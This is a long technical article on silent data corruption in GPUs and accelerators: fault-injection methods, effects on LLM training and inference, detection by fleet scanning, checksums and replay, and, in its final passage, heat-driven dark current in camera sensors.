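In training, the accelerators in a cluster average their gradients, the numbers used to adjust each of the model's weights. With 10,000 accelerators, averaging makes an error on one of them 10,000 times smaller. That makes a 1% error negligible, but an error of 10³⁵ is still 10³¹ after averaging, and every accelerator receives it. Averaging doesn't shrink a NaN ("not a number"), because almost any calculation that includes one gives NaN.

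Chai and colleagues measured how often an error in one component's output changed the model's final output. Errors in normalisation layers generally did so in under 2% of cases, and errors in attention and feed-forward parts did so in roughly 3–6%. The last layer, which scores each possible next word, was the most vulnerable, with a rate of over 18% in the smallest Qwen3 model.

Researchers disagree about which blocks are most vulnerable. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, found that errors in the last three or four blocks did the most harm, probably because few later calculations remain to dampen them, but the difference was small. On one set of science questions, Microsoft's Phi model scored 81–82% with errors in its first 29 blocks and just over 80% with errors in its last three. Chai and colleagues instead found the highest error rate in the first block of Llama 3.2-3B.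 The two teams inserted errors in different ways, and a developer who can protect only a few blocks should test the actual model.

### Three levels of fault injection

An engineer can insert a fault into a simulation of the chip's gates, a less detailed model of the chip, or software running on a real chip. Methods that represent more of the hardware can run less of the neural network.

The gate-level simulation by Tung and colleagues took more than three million simulator hours, even though it ran only small test programs on a reduced GPU design with two processor clusters (an A100 has 108). Simulating a whole training run this way is not feasible, and only the manufacturer has the gate-level design.

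Tyagi and colleagues used a model of the H100 that describes how data moves between its storage registers at each clock tick. Even this model was too slow for training a network, so they ran short recordings of training arithmetic through it, inserted faults, and collected more than 6,000 patterns of wrong output. They then reproduced those patterns in software while real H100s trained a network. This method keeps much of the hardware's behaviour and is fast enough for thousands of runs, but its accuracy is limited by the accuracy of the patterns. The software also gave single-bit flips more weight than multi-bit ones, which doesn't fit the gate-level results below.

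Software injection alone takes even fewer resources. Chai and colleagues used a tool that alters a register while a GPU executes an instruction. Many registers hold memory addresses, so this method produces crashes as well as wrong numbers. One random bit flip caused a crash or a changed output in 21.7% of runs, and eight flips did so in 85.6%. The second figure is close to the 86% ($1 - 0.783^8$) expected if the flips acted independently, so they seem neither to cancel nor to reinforce each other.

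Huang and colleagues worked one level higher and changed a number in a layer's output or in a stored weight. This added only 10–15% to the running time, but the method can't produce a bad address. A tester who uses only this method will miss the crashes that bad addresses cause and may underestimate how often a faulty chip stops a job. In all software injection, the tester also has to choose the pattern of wrong bits, and until recently there was little public evidence about what that pattern should be for a GPU.

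### What faulty gates actually produce

Tung and colleagues compared about 600 million corrupted values with the correct ones:

| What the value became | Share of corrupted values |
|---|---|
| Zero | 50.68% |
| Another ordinary number | 48.31% |
| Infinity or NaN | 1.01% |

Fewer than 40% of the bit-flip errors involved a single bit, compared with 72–98% in earlier reports on ordinary processors. Exponent bits flipped least often, which the team attributes to their simpler circuits. A fault in the control logic that schedules work often corrupted 20–75% of one processor cluster's output, and wrong values tended to recur at regular intervals in memory.

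The figure for zeros may not apply to training jobs. The test programs' output memory started as zeros, and the team thinks many values stayed at zero because the fault kept the results from being written. A training job reuses its memory, so the same fault might leave old data there instead. The percentages also count values, not faults, so one control fault that wipes out a large block adds far more to them than an arithmetic fault that spoils a few numbers.

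Much earlier work assumed that a hardware error flips one random bit in one number. That assumption exaggerates the size of the errors, because half the bits in a bfloat16 number are exponent bits. It also understates how many values go wrong together and leaves out errors that turn values into zeros. No simple correction factor can repair results based on it. The assumption is still reasonable for a cosmic-ray strike that disturbs one storage cell, but it describes a defective GPU poorly.

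A check for infinities and NaNs would miss 99% of the corrupted values. It would detect a larger share of the faults, since a fault that corrupts thousands of values may produce a NaN in at least one of them.

All of these results are for points in the circuit that are permanently stuck. Tung and colleagues argue that the late signals caused by low voltage and heat would follow the same paths and leave similar patterns, but they didn't simulate late signals. The undervolted RTX 3090 also had mostly mantissa errors, which fits their argument, but its results don't support the large share of zeros.

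### What errors do to training

In each training step, the model predicts text in a forward pass, and a number called the loss measures how wrong the predictions were. A backward pass then calculates the gradients, which an optimiser uses to adjust the weights. Four recent studies, including those by Tyagi and colleagues and by Xia and colleagues, tested how silent errors affect this process. The other two are *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026), from the Technical University of Berlin, and *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025), which used defective machines at Amazon.

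| Study | Source of errors | Models and number formats | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyagi and colleagues | Patterns from a chip model, on one of 16 GPUs | GPT-2 with 124 and 355 million weights; FP16, bfloat16, FP8 | 57–76% of runs ended with normal quality, depending on format and model |
| Altenbernd and colleagues | Single flipped bits in matrix multiplications, on one GPU | LLaMA-type, 60 million to 1.3 billion weights; bfloat16 | Recomputing suspect steps removed the damage |
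| Xia and colleagues | Four random flips in each of 10 to 100,000 values, in 1% of steps | 124 million to about 1 billion weights; bfloat16 | Some errors that barely moved the loss did lasting damage |
| Ma and colleagues | Real defects in 15 machines | Llama-3-8B-style model in bfloat16; fine-tuning of Mistral 7B | Little change in loss, but one ruined model |

Tyagi and colleagues ran 7,664 complete training runs, each with at most one faulty GPU. Faults that corrupted up to 1% of steps had no detectable effect on the finished model, but damage appeared at 5% and above. In FP16, with the fault active at every step, the median perplexity was 28.58, compared with the normal 28.54, but the worst 5% of runs ended at 192 or more. Most runs were fine and a few were useless, so an average would be misleading.

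The number format changed the kind of failure. These are the results for the smaller model:

| Format | Normal quality | Quality changed by more than 1% | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| bfloat16 | 67% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 | 58% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

Tyagi and colleagues call FP8 the most resilient format because the runs that don't crash end close to normal, but FP8 runs also crash most often. FP8 could still be the better choice, since an operator can restart a crashed job from a saved copy but may never notice a slightly damaged model. Tyagi and colleagues also say that bfloat16 does better than FP16 because its wider exponent reduces the worst effect of a flip. That explanation is doubtful, as a wider exponent increases the worst effect by the arithmetic above.

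A damaged run could also look healthy. In some runs the loss settled too high without producing any NaNs. In others it followed the normal curve while the weights moved steadily away from those of a fault-free run. Some models whose loss had recovered, or had never looked wrong, still scored lower on two language tests.

Altenbernd and colleagues measured how the frequency of errors affects training loss. They flipped one exponent bit in backward-pass calculations of a model with 60 million weights. After 1,000 steps, the loss was 7.38 with errors in every step, 4.77 with errors in one step in ten, and 4.30 with errors in one step in a thousand, the same as in a normal run. Flips in the mantissa or sign had no measurable effect on the loss.

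They also found a problem with gradient clipping, a common safeguard that shrinks all the gradients when their overall size $\lVert g \rVert$ exceeds a limit $\tau$:

$$\tilde{g} = \frac{\tau}{\lVert g \rVert}\, g$$

If one gradient is infinite, $\tau / \lVert g \rVert$ is zero and every gradient becomes zero. The optimiser then moves the weights using only what it stored from earlier steps. One infinite value could therefore waste a step's work on every machine in the 10,000-accelerator cluster, though the Berlin team tested only a single GPU.

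Their remedy is to watch for a sudden jump in the size of the weight updates and recompute the step when one occurs. They tested it with errors starting about once in 100 steps and lasting up to five steps. Without the remedy, the errors cost 3,000 to 4,000 of the 10,000 steps' worth of progress:

| Weights in model | Loss without errors | Loss with errors | Loss with errors and recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|
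| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

The check slowed training by about 1%. But the team switched the errors off during recomputation, whereas a defective chip might repeat the same mistake. When Xia and colleagues tried the method on Llama 3.2-1B, it slowed training by 12% and left perplexity 1.3 to 2.5 above normal.

Xia and colleagues explain why the loss can fail to reveal a harmful error. Attention scores a query from one word fragment against keys from others, turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and uses the shares to mix the fragments' values. A wrong value enters the mix at full size, so the loss jumps, but later correct training steps repair most of the damage. A wrong query or key changes only the shares, so the result looks normal even though the model has learned from the wrong fragments. These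 errors left the largest deviations at the end of training.

One method protects gradients in the backward pass by multiplying them by $2^{15}$ and dividing by the same factor before the weights change. Without this scaling, a flip in the highest exponent bit of a gradient of $2^{-10}$, or about 0.001, turns it into $2^{118}$, or 3 × 10³⁵. With scaling, the gradient is 32, whose highest exponent bit is already 1, so the same flip turns it into almost zero and the model loses only one gradient. Combined with repeating the calculation of queries and keys and checking the size of each block's output, this method kept perplexity within 0.2 of normal in cases where unprotected training broke down completely, and it slowed training by 1.7–6.8%.

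These errors were extremely harsh. Four random flips in a bfloat16 number hit at least one exponent bit 96% of the time, whereas exponent bits flipped least often in the gate-level simulation. The results show that the protection can withstand very large errors, but they don't show how often a real cluster would need it.

Ma and colleagues measured the pattern of errors directly instead of guessing it. They ran identical calculations on a healthy machine and on each of 15 machines that had failed Amazon's checks, so any difference came from the hardware. In the worst case, the errors changed the gradients by 5.1% of their overall size. Over 2,500 training steps, the loss curves on the defective machines were nearly identical to the healthy machine's, although the weights drifted apart.

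That drift may not be damage in itself, since it proceeded at a similar rate on most of the machines even though some made far more errors than others. When the team fine-tuned a finished model on question-answering tasks, most defective machines changed its answers no more than shuffling the training data differently would have. On one machine, however, the loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning, and the model scored 0% on a test where the healthy version scored 91%. Other machines had similar jumps earlier in the run, so training had time to recover.

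Measuring the errors also reduced them. One machine rarely made errors while the team compared the output of every layer, but its gradients were wrong at every step when the team compared outputs less often. The extra comparisons probably left the processors less busy.

All four studies found that errors can change a model's weights without a clear sign in the loss, and that large or frequent numerical errors are the most dangerous. Their results differ on the forward pass. Altenbernd and colleagues found it fairly robust, while Tyagi and colleagues saw crash rates of about 60% when severe faults hit its outputs. This may be because Altenbernd and colleagues flipped single bits, while Tyagi and colleagues corrupted whole patches of values.

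No study tested a model with more than about 8 billion weights or a cluster of thousands of accelerators. The studies also injected errors far more often than they occur in practice. Google estimated one silent-corruption event every week or two while training its Gemini models.

### What errors do to a model in use

A model in use gets no further training to correct an error, but most errors affect only one answer. The exception is a wrong bit in a stored weight, which affects every answer until the system reloads the weight.

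Huang and colleagues flipped one bit per answer in three FP16 models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion weights, which they tested on 13 sets of questions. Average accuracy fell by up to 4.25 points on multiple-choice questions and 5 points on written answers. On multiple-choice questions, errors did the most harm while the model was generating the first token, because that token is the answer. The team suggests generating it twice and comparing the results.

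These averages don't show how uneven the damage can be. Suppose that flipping the highest exponent bit always ruins the answer and that the other 15 bits never matter. Random flips would then reduce average accuracy by a sixteenth, from 80% to 75%, which is close to the largest drops the team measured. Chai and colleagues found this kind of concentration in 32-bit registers, where flipping the highest exponent bit silently changed the output in 23–24% of runs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2, compared with about 1% or less for most other positions.

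*Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) shows how much damage the worst bit flips in stored weights can do. Flipping one random exponent bit in the first five blocks of Qwen3-30B-A3B cut its accuracy to 6%. This model sends each word fragment to only a few of its many feed-forward sub-networks. A chosen flip in one sub-network reduced accuracy to 0%, although only about 4% of fragments used it. If fragments reached that sub-network at random, a text of 100 fragments would have a 99% chance of using it at least once, and attention can then spread the bad result to every later fragment. Error-correcting memory would repair a single flip, so the result matters most for hardware without it.

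After many hardware errors, a model still gives a plausible answer. Models store intermediate results from text they have already processed, and a server can share these between users whose requests begin the same way. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) describes 2,400 trials that flipped one bit in such stored values for Qwen3-8B. For every bit position except the highest exponent bit, the new text's average similarity in meaning to the original was at least 0.93 out of 1. This somewhat supports the view of Starcloud's chief executive that a flipped bit seldom matters, but a similarity score hardly changes if one dose or date in a long answer is wrong.

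A user who notices such a mistake will probably blame the model. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly studied made-up answers as a software problem and know much less about how hardware contributes. To tell the causes apart, an engineer can turn off the model's random choice of words and run the same request on a second chip that performs the arithmetic in the same order. If the answers differ, at least one chip is making errors.

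## Finding faulty processors in service

Rerunning a request on a second chip can reveal that one of the two is faulty, but in a cluster of 10,000 accelerators the operator first has to know which chips to suspect. Operators test chips before installation, on a schedule afterwards, and while the chips do real work. Each of these checks misses some defective chips, mainly because a defective chip gives correct results nearly all the time.

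### How many clean runs are enough

In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model 50 times with identical settings on a ByteDance GPU that had already produced silent errors. Only one run gave a different result.

Suppose an error appears in each run with probability $p$, independently of the other runs. All $n$ runs then look clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $n$ gives

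$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. About $3/p$ runs therefore give a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. For an error that appears in one run in 50, the rule gives 150 runs, and the exact answer is 149. A tester who stopped after 20 runs would pass such a GPU two times out of three.

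In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied defective GPUs from ByteDance's training clusters. Some gave a wrong result every time the team repeated the calculation that had exposed the fault. Others did so only once in 100 million repeats, so catching them reliably would take 300 million repeats.

The rule only works if the test recreates the conditions that cause the error. If a fault appears only with certain numbers, a certain instruction or a warm chip, and the test doesn't include them, $p$ is zero for that test and no number of clean runs can rule out the fault.

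### Tests before a chip starts work

*Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (Dixit, Boyle and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta's processors are tested. The manufacturer runs automated test patterns on every chip, but can't spend long on each because it has millions to test. The company that assembles the server racks tests them for a few days to a week, and Meta then runs its own burn-in for between a few hours and two days. Finding a fault takes more work at each stage, because engineers have to separate it from problems in more of the surrounding hardware and software.

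Testing used to end after a short burn-in, and operators then relied on error reports from the hardware, which silent faults don't produce. Burn-in can't cover every combination of data, voltage, clock speed and temperature, and some faults develop later. Dixit and colleagues ran the same calculation on one device every day, and the device gave the right answer for six months before it failed.

Zheng and colleagues tracked when defective GPUs at ByteDance first showed errors:

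| When the fault came to light | Share of defective GPUs |
|---|---|
| Burn-in, before deployment | 25% |
| First two months | 25% |
| By six months | 10% |
| Around one year | 40% |

In Alibaba's study of server CPUs, by contrast, tests before deployment caught nine in ten of the faulty processors. Alibaba counted only faults that its test programs could expose, whereas ByteDance also counted GPUs it suspected because a training job had failed. Zheng and colleagues analysed 23 GPUs closely, 13 of which were found this way.

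Zheng and colleagues attribute the late faults to ageing. The GPU vendor suggested that heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the arithmetic circuits, and a GPU's error rate did usually rise after its first error. But a GPU could also leave the factory with a rare defect and work for a year before a new model happened to trigger it. Only a regular test like Dixit and colleagues' daily calculation can distinguish between the two explanations.

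Burn-in also has to cover several number formats, because a defective GPU may fail in only some of them. Zheng and colleagues ran matrix multiplications in six formats on four of the defective GPUs. Each failed in at least one format, but none failed in bfloat16 or FP16. A stress test that multiplied only bfloat16 matrices, which would be a natural choice for a training cluster, would have missed all four.

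### Scanning a fleet

Meta tests its processors throughout their lives with two tools. Fleetscanner runs when a server is already out of use for maintenance, such as a software upgrade. Ripple runs very short tests alongside live work. Dixit and colleagues compared them on one family of CPU defects:

| | Fleetscanner | Ripple |
|---|---|---|
| Tests run | 68 million in its lifetime | 2.5 billion a month |
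| Average length of a test | About 1 minute | About 0.04 seconds |
| Share of known faults it can find | 93% | 77% |
| Share that only this tool finds | 23% | 7% |
| Time to find the 70% that both can find | About 6 months | 15 days |

Ripple finds some faults that Fleetscanner misses because they appear only when a processor switches quickly between test instructions and other work. Ripple can also slow that work down, so Meta had to measure its effect on each type of workload and adjust the tests to fit. Fleetscanner has used about 4 billion seconds of machine time, or 127 machine-years, over roughly three years. The two tools use about the same amount of machine time per month, so Ripple's main advantage is speed.

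The percentages count only faults that at least one of the tools found. Nobody knows how many faults both tools missed, so the true shares are probably lower. According to Meta, Fleetscanner now covers the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days. With a 60-day cycle, a chip that goes bad stays in service for an average of 30 days before it is caught, even if the scan always detects the fault.

Meta also uses Hardware Sentinel, which needs no test time. It analyses program crashes and looks for processor cores with an unusual number of them. Meta reports that it outperformed the testing tools by 41%, but it did poorly on GPUs. Zheng and colleagues tried it and several other methods on GPUs that ByteDance had confirmed as defective:

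| Method | Share of defective GPUs found |
|---|---|
| Hardware diagnostic tools | 30% |
| GPU-Burn, a stress test | 20% |
| PEPPA-X, which searches for inputs likely to expose errors | 37.5% |
| Watching the loss and the size of the gradients | 25% |
| Checking the optimiser's stored values against calculated limits | 50% |
| Hardware Sentinel | 17.5% |
| ByteDance's replay system | 100% |

The first three are synthetic tests, which run made-up calculations instead of the real training job, and even the best of them missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs. The replay system's perfect score means little, because ByteDance used it to identify the defective GPUs. When the team inserted artificial errors, the replay system found 91% of them.

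### Why normal readings don't clear a chip

Defective GPUs at ByteDance showed nothing unusual in their clock speeds or thermal limits, and their memory error counts were unrelated to the silent errors. This is compatible with Alibaba's finding that heat triggers errors in some CPUs, because a defective chip may fail at a temperature that a healthy one tolerates. One of Alibaba's processors made errors above 59 °C, which was well within its allowed range, so its temperature reading would have looked normal too.

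Normal temperature readings rule out overheating, but not a fault that appears only when the chip is warm. Conditions can shift even in a well-cooled data centre. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training its Llama 3 language models, reports that midday heat changed training speed by 1–2%. A test run at night could therefore miss a fault that appears at midday.

ByteDance's papers also seem to disagree about vendor diagnostics. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's Extended Utility Diagnostics flags 70% of faulty GPUs. Lei and colleagues cite this figure, but when they ran the vendor's tests on eight machines known to have made silent errors, the tests caught only two. Zheng and colleagues give a figure of 30% for hardware tools.

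Lei and colleagues attribute the gap to earlier screening, since all eight machines had passed strict stress tests before they joined the cluster. Suppose diagnostics would catch 70 of 100 faulty GPUs. Screening removes those 70, and the remaining 30 are the ones the tool missed. Running it again can catch only faults that come and go or have become worse. On this account, 70% is the share of faults that a first screening catches, and 25–30% is the share of the remaining faults that repeated screening catches. The sample is also very small, and two out of eight is compatible with a true recall anywhere from 3% to 65%. An operator shouldn't rely on the 70% figure for GPUs already in service.

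Diagnostics are also slow, taking several hours per GPU. Running them for eight hours on each of 10,000 accelerators would use 80,000 accelerator-hours. They can cause problems too. At ByteDance, one diagnostic run removed a setting that fixed the GPUs' clock speed, and a training job slowed down.

### Checksums

The surest way to check a calculation is to do it twice, but that at least doubles the cost. Most of the work in training is matrix multiplication, which allows a much cheaper check. If $C = AB$ and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, then $C\mathbf{1}$ adds up each row of $C$, and

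$$C\mathbf{1} = A(B\mathbf{1})$$

The right-hand side gives the same row sums without using $C$. For example, take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 2\\ 3 & 4\end{pmatrix},\quad B = \begin{pmatrix}5 & 6\\ 7 & 8\end{pmatrix},\quad C = \begin{pmatrix}19 & 22\\ 43 & 50\end{pmatrix}$$

Adding up the rows of $B$ gives 11 and 15. Multiplying by $A$ gives $1 \times 11 + 2 \times 15 = 41$ and $3 \times 11 + 4 \times 15 = 93$, which match the row sums of $C$. If a fault turns the 22 into 26, the first row adds up to 45 instead of 41, so that row contains an error of 4.

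*V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) shows how to locate the error with a second checksum, which weights the columns 1, 2, 3 and so on instead of equally. In the example, the first row should give $19 + 2 \times 22 = 63$, but the faulty row gives 71. Dividing the difference of 8 by the error of 4 gives 2, so the error is in column 2, and subtracting 4 there restores the 22. This works only if a row contains a single error.

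Multiplying two matrices of 4,096 rows and columns takes 69 billion multiplications, and the basic checksum adds only 17 million. Moving the data for the checksum takes longer than the arithmetic, and Gao and colleagues measured an average slowdown of 12% from checksums on Ascend accelerators. They put the overhead of duplicate execution at more than 200%.

Low precision causes false alarms. Suppose the first row of $A$ is 31 and 22 instead. The first row of $C$ should then be 309 and 362, which add up to 671. But between 256 and 512, bfloat16 can store only even numbers, so a healthy chip stores 309 as 308, the row adds up to 670, and the checksum is off by 1.

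With 4,096 numbers of this size in a row, the rounding errors typically add up to about 37. The alarm threshold has to be above 100 or so to avoid constant false alarms, so smaller real errors go unnoticed.

Modern accelerators can avoid this problem because they add up the products in 32-bit precision and round to bfloat16 only at the end. Lei and colleagues calculate the row sums before that rounding. In tests with deliberately inserted errors, checksums of the rounded results were similarly reliable only when the errors were about 10,000 times larger. The checksums of rounded results never located a fault in production.

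Checksums miss several kinds of error. A sum taken before rounding can't reveal a fault in the rounding or in writing the result to memory. If a bit in $A$ flips before the multiplication, both sides of the equation use the same wrong number, so they still match. Gao and colleagues' method, applied to bfloat16 results, always caught flips in the four highest exponent bits but at most a fifth of flips in the lowest exponent bit. The errors it misses are usually the less harmful ones.

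### Checks inside the training job

Lei and colleagues built checksums into Aegis, a system that checks training while it runs. When a checksum looks suspicious, Aegis saves the inputs and repeats the calculation later, while the GPU is waiting for data. Training software often saves memory by discarding intermediate results during the forward pass and recalculating them in the backward pass. Aegis also keeps a short fingerprint of each version and compares the two fingerprints bit by bit.

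Aegis found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours. Only three had caused a visible failure, such as a training loss that was not a number (NaN). Aegis found 12 of the incidents by repeating calculations and comparing the results, and the other six through checksums and a looser statistical warning. It kept the training slowdown to 0.86% by running the checksums on only a sample of the calculations. Running them on every calculation added about 1.6–2.4% overhead.

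Recalculating a result on the same GPU and comparing the two answers misses any defect that always gives the same wrong answer for the same input. Lei and colleagues report that none of their incidents repeated reliably, but their most productive check could find only errors that didn't repeat. Some of Zheng and colleagues' GPUs did fail every time.

Aegis is known to have missed one faulty GPU, whose error occurred in a part of the model that Aegis does not cover. Of the 21 statistical warnings, 11 came from GPUs with faults that engineers could reproduce, and 3 came from different GPUs early in training, when the numbers are unusual anyway.

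In one incident, a single bit flipped in a GPU's memory without triggering its error correction. This shows that error correction can fail, although Zheng and colleagues cite it as the reason memory was not the source of silent errors at ByteDance.

Repeating work on a different GPU would catch faults that always give the same wrong answer, and an operator can reduce the extra computation by repeating only a sample. Meta describes a scheme in which spare machines repeat randomly chosen training steps and training stops if the results differ. If an operator repeats 1% of steps and a faulty GPU corrupts 1% of steps, on average one step in 10,000 will be both corrupted and repeated. Sampling therefore finds GPUs that fail often but is slow to find those that fail rarely.

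### How often it happens

Eighteen incidents in 35 million GPU-hours is one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have one about every 19 hours, and the example cluster of 10,000 would have one every eight days. Google's estimate of one every week or two for its Gemini models is similar, although Google used different chips.

In 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs, Meta had 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected. It attributed about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to hardware. Tung and colleagues cite a 1.4% share for silent data corruption, or about six cases in 21 million GPU-hours.

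| What is counted | GPU-hours per incident | Average gap with 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, all 18 incidents | 1.9 million | 19 hours |
| ByteDance, first half (13 incidents) | 1.3 million | 13 hours |
| ByteDance, second half (5 incidents) | 3.5 million | 35 hours |
| ByteDance, only the 3 visible failures | 11.7 million | 5 days |
| Llama 3, interruptions from silent corruption | 3.5 million | 35 hours |

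The Llama 3 figure covers only corruption that interrupted training, so it is fairest to compare it with ByteDance's three visible failures. Meta's rate was then about three times higher. Meta had only six cases and ByteDance three, so chance could explain much of the difference, but Aegis probably also helped by finding faulty GPUs before they caused a crash. The fall between the two halves of ByteDance's deployment supports this, since engineers removed faulty GPUs as Aegis found them.

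### Diagnosis by replay

When training goes wrong, engineers can reload a saved copy of the model (a checkpoint) and repeat the same steps to see which machine gives a different answer. The system in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* does this twice with different groupings. With 24 machines numbered from 0, it first runs the job separately on six groups of four neighbours. If the group with machines 12 to 15 fails, it regroups the machines so that each group contains every sixth one. If the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 then fails, machine 13 is the faulty one, because it is the only machine in both failing groups.

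This method works well only for errors that appear reliably. A fault that shows up in one replay in 50 shows up in both replays only once in 2,500 attempts. With this system, resolving a NaN loss took 71 minutes on average, or about 12,000 GPU-hours on 10,000 GPUs. Zheng and colleagues estimate that finding a fault with a 0.01% occurrence rate this way would take as much computing as training three complete models.

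Replay also requires healthy GPUs to give identical answers, but a change in the network can alter the order in which they add numbers, which can change the last digits of the result. Zheng and colleagues kept the order of additions and messages the same throughout training. This changed training speed by less than 0.01% and cut debugging time by 70%.

The replay system SDCHunter splits the cluster into two halves and gives both the same data. It compares fingerprints of the two halves' results where one group of GPUs passes its work to the next, which adds about 3–4% to the running time. It usually finds the suspect group in fewer than 100 steps, and training can resume without that group within an hour. Engineers then compare every layer's results with those of a healthy group and identify the faulty GPU within another hour. If the halves disagree and it isn't clear which is right, SDCHunter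 adds a third copy on spare machines.

Checking in more detail by recording the result of every operation made training about eight times slower. It could also hide the fault, since heavy recording lowered the error rate on two defective GPUs. A smaller test model is not a substitute, because it uses different operations and numbers from the job that failed.

### Software faults that look like hardware faults

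Engineers can't tell from a crash or a strange answer alone whether the chip or the code caused it. At ByteDance, one GPU made an error while filling in an array, and the program stopped a few lines later with a message about mismatched array sizes, although the code at that line was correct. Engineers usually suspect the software first, which Zheng and colleagues report can waste days or weeks.

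The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why its language model Claude gave worse answers to some users in August and early September 2025. Anthropic found three overlapping software and configuration faults:

- From 5 August, some requests went to servers configured for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic.
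- From 25 August, a configuration error on Google's TPUs sometimes made very unlikely words likely, so an answer in English could contain Thai or Chinese characters.
- A code change deployed at about the same time exposed a bug in the TPU compiler, the program that translates code into chip instructions. A shortcut for finding the most probable next words sometimes returned completely wrong results.

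The compiler bug behaved much like a defective chip. It appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and its behavior changed with the operations that ran before or after it and with whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. The same request could fail once and work the next time. Anthropic's tests missed the problems partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, and the company's privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

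Rerunning the request on a second chip distinguishes the two causes only if both chips are the same type and run the same software, because the TPU bug also disappeared when Anthropic's engineers ran the code on CPUs. One clean run isn't enough when a fault is intermittent, so the $3/p$ rule applies here too.

Some software bugs are as rare as hardware faults. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a training job on about a thousand GPUs that raised an alarm after more than 3,000 steps. Experts experimented for five days without finding the cause, a timing bug in the code for one operation that corrupted a few rows of numbers when the text contained a rare pattern. One step after the error, the loss differed from that of a correct run by only 0.00001. The OpGuard tool compares fingerprints from two runs and reports the first operation where they differ. It has helped diagnose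 20 production bugs, and a separate mode has detected more than 21 cases of silent hardware errors.

Similar bugs are also common in the software that runs trained models. *Ekka* (2026) collected 90 reports of silent errors in two popular examples, vLLM and SGLang.

### What to do when an alarm goes off

The operator should first isolate the suspect machines so that training can continue without them. ByteDance sometimes removes a whole group of eight machines when only one or two are likely to be faulty, because finding the faulty ones would take longer. It keeps spare machines ready, and it calculated that a job on 1,024 machines needed four spares.

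Next, the operator rolls the model back to a checkpoint from before the error, which is often not the latest one. In Zheng and colleagues' tests with artificial errors, warning signs appeared in the loss an average of 127 steps after the error, and in the size of the gradients after 109. If the job saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, at least one checkpoint saved during a delay that long already contains the damage.

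The replay should use the same checkpoint, data and software version as the failed run, at a similar temperature. It isn't worth doing for every alarm. Across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, removing machines that monitoring had already identified resolved 33% of failures, a restart resolved 23%, and returning to older code resolved 9%. Only 1.2% needed a replay. But a successful restart doesn't prove the hardware is healthy, since a GPU that fails one run in 50 will pass 98% of restarts.

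Operators should retire a GPU with a confirmed fault, even if it later passes its tests. After a diagnostic tool reported a memory fault in one GPU, Lei and colleagues restarted it. The GPU then passed every offline test, but the same fault returned a month later. Another GPU raised six warnings in a month, and no offline tool could reproduce the problem. Retiring a GPU like that on suspicion removes 0.01% of a 10,000-GPU cluster's capacity, a much smaller loss than another corrupted training run.

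## Testing sensors outside their rated conditions

Repeating a calculation on a healthy chip can expose a faulty processor but not a faulty camera, because both chips receive the same bad image. Engineers have to test the sensors separately, then together with the network that processes their data.

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts the faults of cameras, lidar and radar by cause: hardware wear, interference from the surroundings, calibration drift, and errors in the sensor's own software. These causes can combine, as they do for the drone on a cold, clear morning.

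### What heat does to a camera

An image sensor turns light into electrons, and each pixel collects them during the exposure. Heat also frees electrons, so a pixel slowly fills up even in total darkness. Engineers call this dark current, and their rule of thumb is that it doubles every 7 °C. Between 25 and 85 °C it would therefore grow by a factor of

$$2^{(85-25)/7} = 2^{8.57} \approx 380$$

Dark current in image sensors doubles with roughly every 7 to 8 °C of warming. The formula in *Updated Inflight Calibration of Hayabusa2's Optical Navigation Camera (ONC) for Scientific Observations* (2018), about a Japanese space probe, gives 6.9 °C. The maker's figure in *Characterization of the GIGAPYX-4600 CMOS visible image sensor* (2026) is 7.2 °C, and *Multispectral CCD-in-CMOS Time Delay Integration imager for high resolution Earth observation* (2021) reports 8.3 °C. These small differences matter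 over a 60 °C rise, where dark current would grow about 400-fold, 320-fold and 150-fold, respectively.

Assuming a fixed doubling interval also overstates the growth in dark current at high temperatures. If dark current follows the Arrhenius formula and doubles every 7 °C near 25 °C, the doubling interval lengthens as the sensor warms. Dark current then rises only about 140-fold by 85 °C, compared with 380-fold for a fixed interval.

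The rule also fails in the cold. *High-Precision Photometry with a scientific CMOS Camera* (2025) reports that below 0 °C, a faint glow from the sensor's own amplifiers dominated and hardly changed with temperature.

To turn the growth into noise, take the CMV20000, a 20-megapixel sensor for industrial cameras. ams-OSRAM's *CMV20000 Datasheet* (2026) gives a dark current of 125 electrons per second at room temperature and a noise of 8 electrons. Electrons arrive at random, so a count of $N$ varies by about $\sqrt{N}$. With a read noise $\sigma_r$, a dark current $I_d$, an exposure $t$ and a light signal of $S$ electrons, the total noise is

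$$\sigma = \sqrt{\sigma_r^2 + I_d\,t + S}$$

| In a 10-millisecond exposure | 25 °C | 85 °C (380-fold) |
|---|---|---|
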